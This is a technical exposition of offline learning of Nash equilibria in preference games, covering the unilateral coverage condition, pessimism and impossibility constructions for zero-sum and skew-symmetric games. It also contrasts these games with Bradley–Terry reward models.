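# Unilateral coverage conditions for offline learning of Nash equilibria in preference games

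## Background: preference games, equilibria and learning from a fixed dataset

In a preference game, two policies respond to the same prompt, and the score is how often people prefer one response to the other. Researchers use these games to train language models on human comparisons. In that setting, a policy is the model's rule, usually randomized, for turning a prompt into a response. The aim is to find an equilibrium policy, which is one that no other policy beats on average.

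In many applications, the learner cannot ask people for new comparisons and has to work from an existing dataset. What it can learn depends on which pairs of responses the dataset compares. Under unilateral coverage, the dataset must compare the equilibrium policy with every alternative, but it need not compare the alternatives with one another.

### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single matrix of payoffs describes the whole game. The row player, or max player, picks a row and wants a large entry. The column player, or min player, picks a column and wants a small one. For example:

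| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | 0 |
| **Down** | 1 | 2 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The row player's best response to Left is Up, which earns 3 while Down earns 1, and the best response to Right is Down. The column player's best response to Up is Right, and to Down it is Left. So in every cell, one of the two players would do better by switching strategies.

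A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. No single cell of this matrix qualifies, but the players may randomise. If the row player chooses Up a quarter of the time, both columns yield an average of 1.5. If the column player chooses Left half the time, both rows also average 1.5. Neither player can then gain by switching, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. It is called a mixed equilibrium because the players randomise, whereas a pure equilibrium is a single cell. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed, and that all equilibria of a game have the same value, which is 1.5 here.

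The duality gap measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the payoff that a best response would earn against the column player's strategy, minus the payoff that the row player's strategy would earn against its worst opponent. For the pair Down and Right, the best response to Right earns 2 and Down earns 1 against its worst opponent, so the gap is 1. For Up and Left, the gap is 3 − 0 = 3. For the mixed equilibrium it is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and only an equilibrium has a gap of zero. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses the same measure for Markov games, in which the players meet over several steps and their joint moves change the state of play. In practice, "learning the equilibrium" means finding an ε-approximate equilibrium, which is a pair with a gap of at most ε.

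### Preference games

Write P(a ≻ b | x) for the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response a to response b, given prompt x. Averaging over prompts, and over the responses that two policies produce, gives the rate at which one policy wins against the other. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed to train a language model towards the policy whose worst-case win rate is highest:

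π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

(A "response" alone is a piece of text; a "best response" is always a strategy or policy.)

The preference score ℓ(a, b) = 2P(a ≻ b) − 1 rescales the win rate to run from −1 to 1, so a win rate of 50% scores zero. If 80% of people prefer a to b, then ℓ(a, b) = 0.6 and ℓ(b, a) = −0.6. In general, ℓ(a, b) = −ℓ(b, a). This property is called skew symmetry, and it implies that any response scores zero against itself.

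Skew symmetry makes the value of every preference game zero. The column player can hold the score to zero by copying the row player's policy, so the row player cannot guarantee more than zero. For the same reason, the column player cannot force the score below zero. By the minimax theorem, the two guarantees are equal, so both are zero. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call it the minimax winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, had named it the von Neumann winner. Both players can use the same policy, so the learner needs to output only one. The duality gap of that policy is twice the highest score any opponent can get against it. A gap of 0.2 means that the strongest opponent scores 0.1, a win rate of 55%.

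The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a scalar reward to the comparisons and then trains the model to maximise it. Usually the fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a beats b depends only on the difference between their two rewards. Any such reward puts all responses in one order, and a population need not have one. Suppose a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The scores are those of rock-paper-scissors, divided by three:

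| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **B** | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

No response in this example is best, because each one loses to another by two to one. A reward that matched these preferences would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, barring ties, a reward that agrees with the majority on every pair exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The game has a solution with or without a cycle. In this example, the solution is the policy that gives A, B and C with probability one third each, which ties with every opponent.

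Small changes in the population also affect the two approaches differently. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent, and the three firm preferences form a cycle. With equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium is again a third for each response. If one type's share shrinks by ε and the other two grow by ε/2, the equilibrium probabilities shift by the same small amounts. The reward-maximising policy, however, always gives one response when ε is slightly positive and always gives a different one when ε is slightly negative.

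How often cycles arise is less clear. For three responses, Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. When at least three labellers draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result also covers some cases where certain responses are likelier to rank high, but it still assumes that labellers draw their rankings independently. On many real prompts, people agree far more than this model implies, so the theorem is better used as evidence that long lists of responses usually contain cycles than as an estimate for any given dataset.

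The equilibrium can be pure even when some responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give a game with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with win rates between 51% and 53%. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other, and the equilibrium is to always give it. Without ties, a pure equilibrium exists only when there is a Condorcet winner.

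Dudík and colleagues studied web-search ranking functions, which they compared using simulated clicks. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists fell rapidly as they put more rankers into a game. But among more than a million preference matrices, the equilibrium almost always used one or three rankers and never more than five. These figures may not carry over to model responses, where the number of responses an equilibrium uses considerably affects how much data is needed to learn it.

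### Offline learning and pessimism

Offline learning uses a fixed dataset and allows no new queries. Jiang and Xie (2025) give the usual motive in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. When patients, students or users are part of the environment, trying untested decisions can harm them, while logs of past decisions are already available. In preference games, each record contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. The policy that produced the responses is called the behaviour policy. It may or may not be the same as the reference policy. Many versions of the objective include a penalty that keeps the learned policy close to the reference policy.

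An offline learner has to judge policies that act differently from the one that produced its data. Let D(a) be the share of the data on action a, and π(a) the probability that a candidate policy chooses it. If the candidate always chooses an action that makes up a tenth of the data, the density ratio π(a)/D(a) is 10, and only 100 of every 1,000 records bear on that action. If the data never include the action, the ratio is infinite. The policy's concentrability coefficient is the largest density ratio over all actions. As Jiang and Xie explain, the mean squared error of any estimate, averaged over the candidate policy's actions, is at most this coefficient times the mean squared error over the data. An estimate that fits the data well is therefore also accurate for the candidate policy when the coefficient is small, but may not be when it is large.

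For a single agent, pessimism removes the apparent need for a small coefficient for every policy being compared on estimated value. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a choice among several options. The best option always gives a reward of 1/2, and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The data contain the best option hundreds of times and some bad option once, when it happened to give 1. Picking the highest average picks the bad option. The pessimistic rule subtracts from each average a penalty that shrinks as the count grows, and picks the highest result. With ten options and 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives a penalty of about 1.95 for an option seen once and 0.065 for one seen 900 times, so the bad option scores −0.95 and the best one 0.435. In general, with high probability,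 the chosen option's true reward is at least its penalised score. That score is at least the best option's penalised score, because the rule picks the highest. The best option's penalised score is, in turn, below its true reward by at most twice its penalty. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best option, and depends only on how often the data contain that option. Poor data on bad options does no harm, because it only lowers their scores. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) extends the result to sequential decisions, where the data need to cover only the situations and actions that the optimal policy meets.

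### Three coverage conditions

A dataset from a game covers pairs of actions, and Cui and Du distinguish three conditions on which pairs it must include. Single-policy coverage requires data on every pair that can occur when both players follow their equilibrium policies. Unilateral coverage also requires data on every pair that can occur when one player follows the equilibrium policy and the other plays anything. Uniform coverage requires data on every pair. In games with several states, the first two conditions apply only to states that the relevant policies can reach, while uniform coverage applies to all states.

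The picture below shows a preference game with five responses in which response 2 is a Condorcet winner, so that the equilibrium is pure.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | · | U | · | · | · |
| **2** | U | E | U | U | U |
| **3** | · | U | · | · | · |
| **4** | · | U | · | · | · |
| **5** | · | U | · | · | · |

Single-policy coverage requires the dataset to cover only cell E, unilateral coverage requires the cross of nine cells formed by E and every U, and uniform coverage requires all 25 cells.

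Skew symmetry leaves fewer distinct comparisons to cover in a preference game than in a general game. Comparing response 2 with response 4 fills two cells, and the diagonal is known to be zero without any data. The cross therefore contains four distinct comparisons, the winner against each of the others, out of ten in the whole matrix. Cell E compares response 2 with itself, so any recorded outcome is random, with probability 1/2 either way.

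The unilateral coefficient, C_uni, turns the condition into a number. Let π* be the equilibrium policy and D(a, b) the share of the data on the pair (a, b), for a given prompt. Then

C_uni = the maximum, over all policies π and all pairs (a, b), of π*(a)π(b)/D(a, b) and π(a)π*(b)/D(a, b).

Each fraction is a density ratio for a unilateral deviation. The deviating player can put all its weight on one response, so the formula simplifies to the largest value of max{π*(a), π*(b)}/D(a, b). With several prompts, the maximum is also taken over prompts. In the five-response game, C_uni is 9 if the data are spread evenly over the nine cells of the cross, and 25 if they are spread evenly over all 25 cells. If any cell of the cross gets only one record in a thousand, the coefficient is at least 1,000, and if any gets none, it is infinite. For Markov games, Cui and Du write the same quantity as C*. They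 replace the products of probabilities with the frequency at which each pair of policies reaches a given state and pair of actions at a given step. If a game has several equilibria, they use the one with the smallest coefficient.

The cross is thin because the equilibrium is pure. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the equilibrium plays all three moves, so the cross includes all nine cells. Single-policy, unilateral and uniform coverage then all require the same cells. In general, if the equilibrium uses k of K responses, the cross has K² − (K − k)² cells. With a thousand responses, that is 1,999 of a million cells when k is 1 and 5,991 when k is 3. For equilibria that use few responses, like those Dudík and colleagues found, unilateral coverage would require far fewer cells than uniform coverage.

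A low C_uni does not mean that few response pairs need data. When the data are spread evenly over all nine pairs, C_uni is (1/3)/(1/9) = 3 for rock-paper-scissors and 9 for a three-response game with a pure equilibrium. The value is lower for rock-paper-scissors because its mixed equilibrium puts less weight on each pair, even though it requires data on more pairs.

For language models a count of cells is hopeless anyway, since no dataset contains more than a sliver of the possible responses. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, therefore define C_uni through a class of candidate payoff functions. For each pair of responses they ask how far two candidates can disagree there, relative to how far they disagree on the data:

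D²(x, a, b) is the largest value of (g(x, a, b) − h(x, a, b))² / (the average of (g − h)² over the data) over all candidates g and h.

C_uni is then the largest average of D² that any unilateral deviation can produce. If preferences depend on a few features of the responses, comparisons of some pairs determine the payoffs of many others, so C_uni can be finite even when most of the cross has no data.

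Under either definition, the condition refers to an equilibrium that the learner does not know. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) argues that this makes the condition impossible to verify in practice, and ill-posed in games that are not zero-sum, where different equilibria can require different data. The objection is weaker as a criticism of the algorithms, since Cui and Du's does not take C* as an input, but it does mean that someone with a dataset cannot directly check whether it satisfies the condition.

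*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) points out that unilateral coverage is a stronger requirement than the one for a single agent. Intuitively, games should need more, because calling something an equilibrium is a claim about what would happen if a player deviated, and data on the equilibrium alone contain no deviations, as Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) observe in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*. The proofs confirm the intuition that one cell is too few, but that does not show that the whole cross is necessary. A learner might be able to do without a few of its cells, or a pessimistic rule might make up for them as it does for a single agent. It is also not obvious that the cross is enough, since the other 16 of the 25 cells in the picture may then have no data. The proofs have to settle how much of the matrix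 the data must cover before some algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in every game that meets the condition.

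## Impossibility proofs for general zero-sum games

To prove that a dataset is insufficient for learning an equilibrium, it is enough to find two games that fit it equally well but have no approximate equilibrium in common. An algorithm receives only the data, so it behaves the same way in both games and must fail in at least one. More records do not help when the games differ only in a cell that the data never contain, because any further record is equally likely in either game.

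For a single agent choosing among options, this method yields no counterexample if the data contain the best option. Suppose two problems fit the same data, and the data contain the best option of each. With enough records, the data determine the payoffs of both options. These payoffs are the same in the two problems, so the option with the higher payoff is best in both. In a game, whether a cell is an equilibrium also depends on the other cells in its row and column, some of which may be missing from the data.

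### Two games and one missing cell

Cui and Du prove their impossibility theorem with two games in which each player has two actions. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the games differ only in the bottom-left cell:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **a2** | 0 in Game 1, 1 in Game 2 | 0.75 |

The data are spread evenly over the other three cells and never contain (a2, b1).

In Game 1, the column player does better with b1 whatever the row player does. Against b1, the row player earns 0.25 with a1 and 0 with a2, so the only equilibrium is (a1, b1). In Game 2, the row player does better with a2 whatever the column player does. Against a2, the column player concedes 0.75 with b2 and 1 with b1, so the only equilibrium is (a2, b2).

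The data contain both of these cells, so single-policy coverage holds in both games. They also contain (a1, b2), which is a unilateral deviation in both. The only other unilateral deviation is the missing cell, which gives the row player's payoff from deviating in Game 1 and the column player's in Game 2.

Cui and Du state, without showing the calculation, that no algorithm can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25 here. For the calculation, let p be the probability of a2 under the learner's row policy, and q the probability of b2 under its column policy.

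- In Game 1, a best response to the column policy earns the larger of 1/4 + q/4 (by playing a1) and 3q/4 (by playing a2). The row policy's worst opponent always plays b1, which leaves it 1/4 − p/4.
- In Game 2, the best response to the column policy is always a2, which earns 1 − q/4. The worst opponent leaves the row policy the smaller of 1/4 + 3p/4 (by playing b1) and 1/2 + p/4 (by playing b2).

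Subtracting gives the two gaps:

gap in Game 1 = p/4 + max{q/4, 3q/4 − 1/4}

gap in Game 2 = 1 − q/4 − min{1/4 + 3p/4, 1/2 + p/4}

The gap in Game 1 is therefore at least p/4 + q/4, and the gap in Game 2 is at least 1/2 − p/4 − q/4. Whatever p and q are, the two gaps add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 0.25. Some possible outputs show how the error moves between the games:

| Learner's output | Gap in Game 1 | Gap in Game 2 |
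|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| a2 and b2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| a1 and b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a2 and b1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| each action half the time (p = q = ½) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Randomising cannot bring the larger of the two gaps below 0.25, because the bound holds for every p and q, and it does not improve on the best pure output, a2 and b1. If the learner instead tosses a coin to decide which pair of policies to output, the average gaps in the two games still add up to at least 1/2, because the gaps do so for each possible output. For example, tossing a coin between the two equilibria gives an average gap of 0.375 in each game.

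Pessimism does not make up for the missing cell either. A pessimistic row player assumes that the cell's payoff is 0, as in Game 1, and chooses a1. A pessimistic column player assumes that it is 1, as in Game 2, and chooses b2. The resulting gap is 0.5 in both games, twice the best achievable. Optimistic players would choose a2 and b1 and do better in this example, but that depends on the particular payoffs.

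*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares unilateral coverage with the data a single agent needs. If the column player's policy is fixed at its equilibrium, the row player faces a one-player problem. Unilateral coverage requires data on all of the row player's actions in that problem, whereas a single agent would need data only on the best one. The extra data are needed to choose the column player's policy, because whether b1 is a safe choice depends on what a2 would earn against it, even if the row player never plays a2.

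### The general theorem

Cui and Du's theorem concerns a class of one-step games, each paired with a data distribution. In every pair, the data miss at most one deterministic deviation (one in which the player does not randomise). For all the others, the density ratio is at most 2A + 2B, where A and B are the numbers of actions of the row and column players. For every algorithm, the class contains a game on which the algorithm's gap is at least 0.25, however many records it receives.

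The limit on the density ratio ensures that every other cell that matters gets a reasonable share of the records, so the algorithm must fail because of the one missing deviation rather than because the data on other deviations are extremely sparse.

Unilateral coverage needs to be checked only for deterministic deviations. Every cell that a randomised deviation can reach is also reached by some deterministic deviation, so data that cover all the deterministic deviations cover the randomised ones too. The same holds in games with several steps, because a deterministic policy can reach any situation that a randomised policy can by taking the same actions along the way. The smallest possible violation of unilateral coverage is therefore a single uncovered deterministic deviation.

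In the published version, *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?*, Cui and Du extend the example to any number of actions. With five each, the game looks like this:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **a2** | 0 or 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **a3** | 0 | 0 | · | · | · |
| **a4** | 0 | 0 | · | · | · |
| **a5** | 0 | 0 | · | · | · |

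The row player earns nothing by playing an extra row against b1 or b2, and the column player concedes the maximum by playing an extra column against a1 or a2. Neither player gains by using them, whatever the cells marked with dots contain, so the bound of 0.25 still holds. The records are divided equally among the 15 cells that contain a single number, so the density ratio is 15. In general, the ratio is 2A + 2B − 5, which is within the theorem's limit.

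The equilibrium's cross has nine cells in either game, and the data contain eight of them. If each player had a thousand actions, the data would contain 1,998 of the cross's 1,999 cells. How much of the cross the data cover is therefore a poor guide to whether an algorithm can find the equilibrium.

The result also holds for games with more steps, since the other steps can have zero reward. Cui and Du add that the same example works for turn-based games, in which the column player sees the row player's move before answering. They give no figure for this case, but by a similar calculation the lowest gap a learner can guarantee is 2/9, or about 0.22. The learner achieves it by playing a2 with probability 8/9, answering a1 with b1, and answering a2 with b2 a third of the time. Seeing the row player's move helps a little, but the column player still does not know how much b1 would concede after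 a2.

### A concurrent result about linear games

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*. They study Markov games whose payoffs and transitions are linear functions of known features, a setting that includes finite games. They give two negative results, which support different claims.

One result uses a pair of three-by-three games with payoffs between −1 and 1:

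| Game 1 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| **a2** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **a3** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

| Game 2 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **a2** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **a3** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (a2, b2) in Game 1 and (a3, b3) in Game 2. The data contain only these two cells, and both pay 0 in both games. The gap in Game 1 is 2 minus the sum of the probabilities the learner gives to a2 and b2. In Game 2, it is the sum of the probabilities the learner gives to a1, a2, b1 and b2. The two gaps add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is at least 1. As a share of the payoff range, this lower bound is twice Cui and Du's.

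The error is larger in Zhong and colleagues' example because the data for each game lack all four deviations from the equilibrium, whereas Cui and Du's data lack one. The example proves that single-policy coverage is not enough, but it leaves open whether data on, for example, three of the four deviations would be enough.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which limits how fast the error can shrink. They measure coverage by relative uncertainty, which is the largest statistical uncertainty for any unilateral deviation from an equilibrium, taken at the equilibrium where this is smallest. For Game 1 above, it equals 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of records on the least-sampled cell of the cross, so it is 0.1 when that cell has 99 records and 1 when it has none. They prove that for any algorithm there are a game and a large dataset on which the expected ratio of the gap to the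 relative uncertainty is at least some positive constant. They describe the constant as absolute, although in their proof it shrinks as the number of actions grows.

The proof again uses two games, but this time enough records would distinguish them. The row player's first move leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives no reward. In one game, the first action is slightly more likely than the others to reach the good state, and in the other game the second action is. The proof sets this difference according to the size of the dataset. With 200 records on these two actions, the better one reaches the good state with probability 0.506 and every other action does so with probability 0.494. No test can reliably distinguish the games from so few records. As the dataset grows, the difference can shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the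 number of records, so the guaranteed error cannot fall faster than that.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that no coverage condition between single-policy and unilateral coverage is enough. Cui and Du disagree, arguing that Zhong and colleagues show only that learning can fail without unilateral coverage, not that it fails under every weaker condition. Zhong and colleagues' proof supports this reading. The datasets in their lower bound sample all the relevant pairs about equally often, so no deviation is missing. The column player's moves have no effect, so both games reduce to one-player problems. The bound shows how many records the learner needs once the cross is covered, and Cui and Du's theorem shows what happens when part of the cross is missing.

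Cui and Du's lower bound on the error also comes from the single-agent case. A single-agent problem is a game in which one player has only one action, so its lower bound applies to games too. With S states, H steps and n samples, the error is at least of order √(C\*SH³/n), where C\* is the unilateral coefficient.

### Learning from equilibrium play without payoffs

Deviations also cause problems in imitation learning, where a learner tries to copy equilibrium players from data that contain their actions but no payoffs. Cui and Du's example does not apply to this setting, because its game has only one step, and in a one-step game copying the observed actions reproduces the equilibrium.

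With several states, imitation can fail too. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that for every algorithm restricted to a fixed set of recordings of equilibrium play, there is a Markov game in which the gap stays constant even with infinite data and full knowledge of how moves change the state. This happens because an opponent who deviates can steer play into states that equilibrium play never reaches, where the learner has nothing to copy. The relevant coefficient compares how often each state occurs under deviations with how often it occurs in equilibrium play. The problem goes away if the learner can ask the expert what to do in states it chooses. Freihaut and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches a gap of ε with on the order of 1/ε⁴ such queries, provided that it can also compute best responses.

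*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) adds a lower bound on the number of recordings needed. Its proof starts from matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Changing the payoffs slightly gives two games whose values differ by ε and whose equilibrium policies are nearly the same. Telling the two games apart takes on the order of 1/ε² recordings. As in Zhong and colleagues' lower bound, enough data will eventually distinguish the games.

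### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Cui and Du call unilateral coverage the necessary and sufficient condition for solving offline zero-sum games. Both claims are about a whole class of games. The condition is sufficient because a single algorithm, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to equilibrium in every game that meets it (proved in a later section). It is necessary because no algorithm succeeds in every game that meets a looser condition, under which any one deviation may be missing from the data.

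No algorithm can succeed in both of Cui and Du's games, but this does not mean that each game needs data on its whole cross. For any particular game, an algorithm that always outputs that game's equilibrium succeeds without data. For example, an algorithm that always outputs (a1, b1) has a gap of zero in the first game and 0.75 in the second.

Cui and Du also write that no weaker assumption allows learning. This is right for conditions that specify how many deviations the data may miss, regardless of their payoffs, but too strong if the condition can also refer to payoffs. Suppose the equilibrium gives the row player the highest payoff possible. No deviation by the row player can then improve on it, so the learner needs only data on the equilibrium row policy's payoff against each column. A condition that made an exception for such games would be weaker than unilateral coverage and would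 still allow learning. Cui and Du note in a footnote that some conditions are neither weaker nor stronger than others, so there could be more than one minimal condition.

Zhang and colleagues call unilateral coverage necessary only "in the worst-case". They add that it was unclear whether weaker coverage might be enough in other cases, and their own condition is never stronger than unilateral coverage and sometimes much weaker. Some later papers leave out the worst-case qualification. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, for example, credits Cui and Du with showing that unilateral coverage is necessary for learning a Nash equilibrium offline. Nika and colleagues credit the necessity result to Zhong and colleagues, whose proofs do not settle whether the intermediate conditions are enough.

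Whether unilateral coverage is necessary also depends on which games the algorithm has to handle. Cui and Du's class contains general zero-sum games, and a smaller class, such as preference games, might need less data. The two-by-two example does not apply to preference games, because skew symmetry would let the learner infer the missing cell from the diagonally opposite one.

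## Impossibility proofs for preference games

The two games in Cui and Du's impossibility proof are not skew-symmetric, so the proof does not cover preference games. Skew-symmetry might have made single-policy coverage sufficient, since the learner has to find only one policy and each comparison determines two entries of the payoff matrix.

Single-policy coverage, if taken literally, fails for a trivial reason. Suppose there are two responses, and the data compare each of them only with itself. Every recorded choice is then a coin toss, so the data would look the same whether the first response always beats the second or the second always beats the first. Any policy the learner outputs has a duality gap of at least 1 in one of these two cases.

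Usually both responses to a prompt are drawn independently from the same behaviour policy, so data that contain two responses also contain comparisons between them. Coverage can then be measured for each response separately, by the density ratio between a policy and the behaviour policy. With such data, a counterexample can no longer be built from only two responses. If the data contain both, they include the only comparison that matters. If they contain just one, single-policy coverage implies that it is a minimax winner, and the learner can output it. A counterexample needs at least a third response that is absent from the data.

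### The theorem and its proof

Huang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 7.1 that data covering a minimax winner is not always enough to learn one. Their counterexample has two preference models and one behaviour policy. Under each model, some minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2, and the learner knows that one of the two models is true. For every algorithm and every number of records, the expected duality gap is still at least 1/8 under one of the models.

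The construction has a single prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. The behaviour policy gives a and b half the time each. All scores among a, b and c are zero, and the two games differ only in how these three do against d:

| Score against d | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Game 2** | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In Game 1, a ties with everything, so it is a minimax winner. In Game 2, the same is true of b. Each winner has a density ratio of 1/(1/2) = 2. The data contain only ties and never include c or d.

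Let π(a) be the probability that the learner's policy gives a, and so on. The strongest opponent in Game 1 plays either c, which scores π(d), or d, which scores π(b) − π(c). In Game 2 it plays d, which scores π(a) + π(c). The duality gap is twice the strongest opponent's score:

gap in Game 1 = 2 max{π(d), π(b) − π(c)}

gap in Game 2 = 2(π(a) + π(c))

Twice the larger of two numbers is at least their sum, so the gap in Game 1 is at least π(d) + π(b) − π(c), which equals 1 − π(a) − 2π(c). Adding the gap in Game 2 gives at least 1 + π(a). One of the two gaps is therefore at least 1/2. (The printed proof splits the policies into two cases and leaves out those for which π(a) + π(c) lies between 1/4 and 1/2. The inequality here covers them too.)

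The theorem's 1/8 is smaller because Huang and colleagues finish with a general-purpose inequality, which bounds the error in terms of how much evidence each record provides for one game over the other. The inequality is looser by a constant factor because it also covers cases where the records provide some evidence. Here they provide none, so the learner's output has the same distribution in both games. The expected gaps therefore add up to at least 1, and the bound of 1/2 follows directly. This bound is the best possible for this pair of games, since choosing b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each gives a gap of exactly 1/2 in both. A gap of 1/2 means that some opponent wins 62.5% of the time, while a gap of 1/8 means about 53%.

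### An example with three responses

Three responses are enough if the numbers are chosen with some care. Suppose the data again contain only a and b, in equal shares, and that these two tie. In Game 1, a beats the unseen response c three times out of four, and c always beats b. In Game 2, a and b swap roles. The scores are:

| Game 1 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
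| **c** | −1/2 | 1 | 0 |

| Game 2 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **c** | 1 | −1/2 | 0 |

Nothing beats a in Game 1 and nothing beats b in Game 2, so each is a minimax winner in its game, with a density ratio of 2. A mixture of a and b is also a minimax winner in Game 1 as long as it plays b at most a third of the time, because c then gains no more against b than it loses to a. In Game 2, the same limit applies to a. A policy that uses only a and b cannot meet both limits, and any use of c leaves a positive gap.

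The gaps are:

gap in Game 1 = max{π(c), 2π(b) − π(a)}

gap in Game 2 = max{π(c), 2π(a) − π(b)}

Let M be the larger of the two. M is at least π(c). The other two terms add up to π(a) + π(b), which is 1 − π(c), so 2M is at least 1 − π(c). Together these give 3M ≥ 1. No policy can therefore keep both gaps below 1/3, and the uniform policy achieves exactly that:

| Learner's output | Gap in Game 1 | Gap in Game 2 |
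|---|---|---|
| always a | 0 | 2 |
| always b | 2 | 0 |
| always c | 1 | 1 |
| a and b, half each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a, b and c, a third each | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Choosing a policy at random does not help here either, because the gap is a convex function of the policy.

Mixing a and b equally fails as a hedge, even though one of them is a minimax winner whichever game is true, because c gains more against the wrong one than it loses to the right one. Against the mixture, c scores half of 1 minus half of 1/2, which is 1/4. If the two margins were equal, c would break even, the mixture would be a minimax winner in both games, and the example would prove nothing. The margin by which c loses cannot be zero either, because c would then be a minimax winner in both games and the learner could output it. As long as a and b swap roles between the games, no choice of margins raises the bound above about 0.34.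 Without that restriction, three responses can also give a bound of 1/2. In one such example, a and b tie in both games. In Game 1, a always beats c and c always beats b. In Game 2, c always beats a and ties with b. The learner's best output is then b with probability 1/2 and a and c with probability 1/4 each, which has a gap of 1/2 in both games.

In the example where a and b swap roles, pessimism leads to the uniform policy, which has the smallest worst-case gap any method can achieve.

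Knowing that only two models are possible does not help, because they differ by 1.5 on the comparison of a and c but are identical on the data. The unilateral coefficient is therefore infinite even when it is defined through the class of candidate models rather than by counting cells.

### How little has to be missing

Theorem 7.1 rules out only single-policy coverage, but the three-response example can be extended to rule out stronger conditions. The extension adds any number of responses that always lose to a, b and c, and the behaviour policy produces all of them but still never produces c. Moving probability from one of these weak responses to c never raises any opponent's score, so the weak responses don't help the learner and the bound of 1/3 still holds. With a thousand responses in total, the data contain 998 of the 999 distinct comparisons with the winner that unilateral coverage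 requires, and learning still fails.

Unilateral coverage is thus necessary for preference games in the same worst-case sense as for general zero-sum games. Skew symmetry reduces the number of comparisons to collect, but each remaining comparison is still needed for some game in the class.

When one behaviour policy generates both responses, the data can include every comparison with the winner only if the policy gives every response some probability. Such a policy can also produce every other pair, so unilateral and uniform coverage hold or fail together, though they still differ in degree. Suppose the policy generates the winner half the time and each of nine other responses one time in 18. Each ordered pair of the winner and another response then makes up one record in 36, while each ordered pair of two others makes up one in 324. The unilateral coefficient is therefore 36, and the uniform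 coefficient is 324.

### Why scalar rewards change the answer

Under the Bradley–Terry model, single-policy coverage is enough. The impossibility proof does not apply because it needs a response c that loses to a and beats b even though a and b tie. Tied responses have the same reward under this model, so c must have the same win rate against both.

The argument does not depend on an exact tie. Suppose a is best in one world and b is best in another, and the data contain both responses. The data then determine a's reward minus b's, so this difference is the same in both worlds. It cannot be negative in the first world or positive in the second, so it must be zero, and a and b are tied for best in both worlds. In a preference game, knowing how a and b compare does not determine how either compares with c.

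Requiring a consistent ranking would rule out the example as it stands, since a ranking with a above c and c above b cannot have a and b tied. But a ranking alone does not give a useful guarantee. If a instead beats b 50.1% of the time in Game 1, and b beats a 50.1% of the time in Game 2, the majority preferences are transitive in both games, with the order a, c, b in Game 1 and b, c, a in Game 2. Telling the games apart takes about a million comparisons of a with b. With ten thousand, the learner is almost as badly off as before, and choosing b in Game 1 still has a gap of 2. The margin can be arbitrarily small, so no number of records that depends only on coverage is enough for all such games. Under Bradley–Terry, by contrast, a win rate of 50.1% means a reward difference of only 0.004, and choosing the worse of the two loses at most that much.

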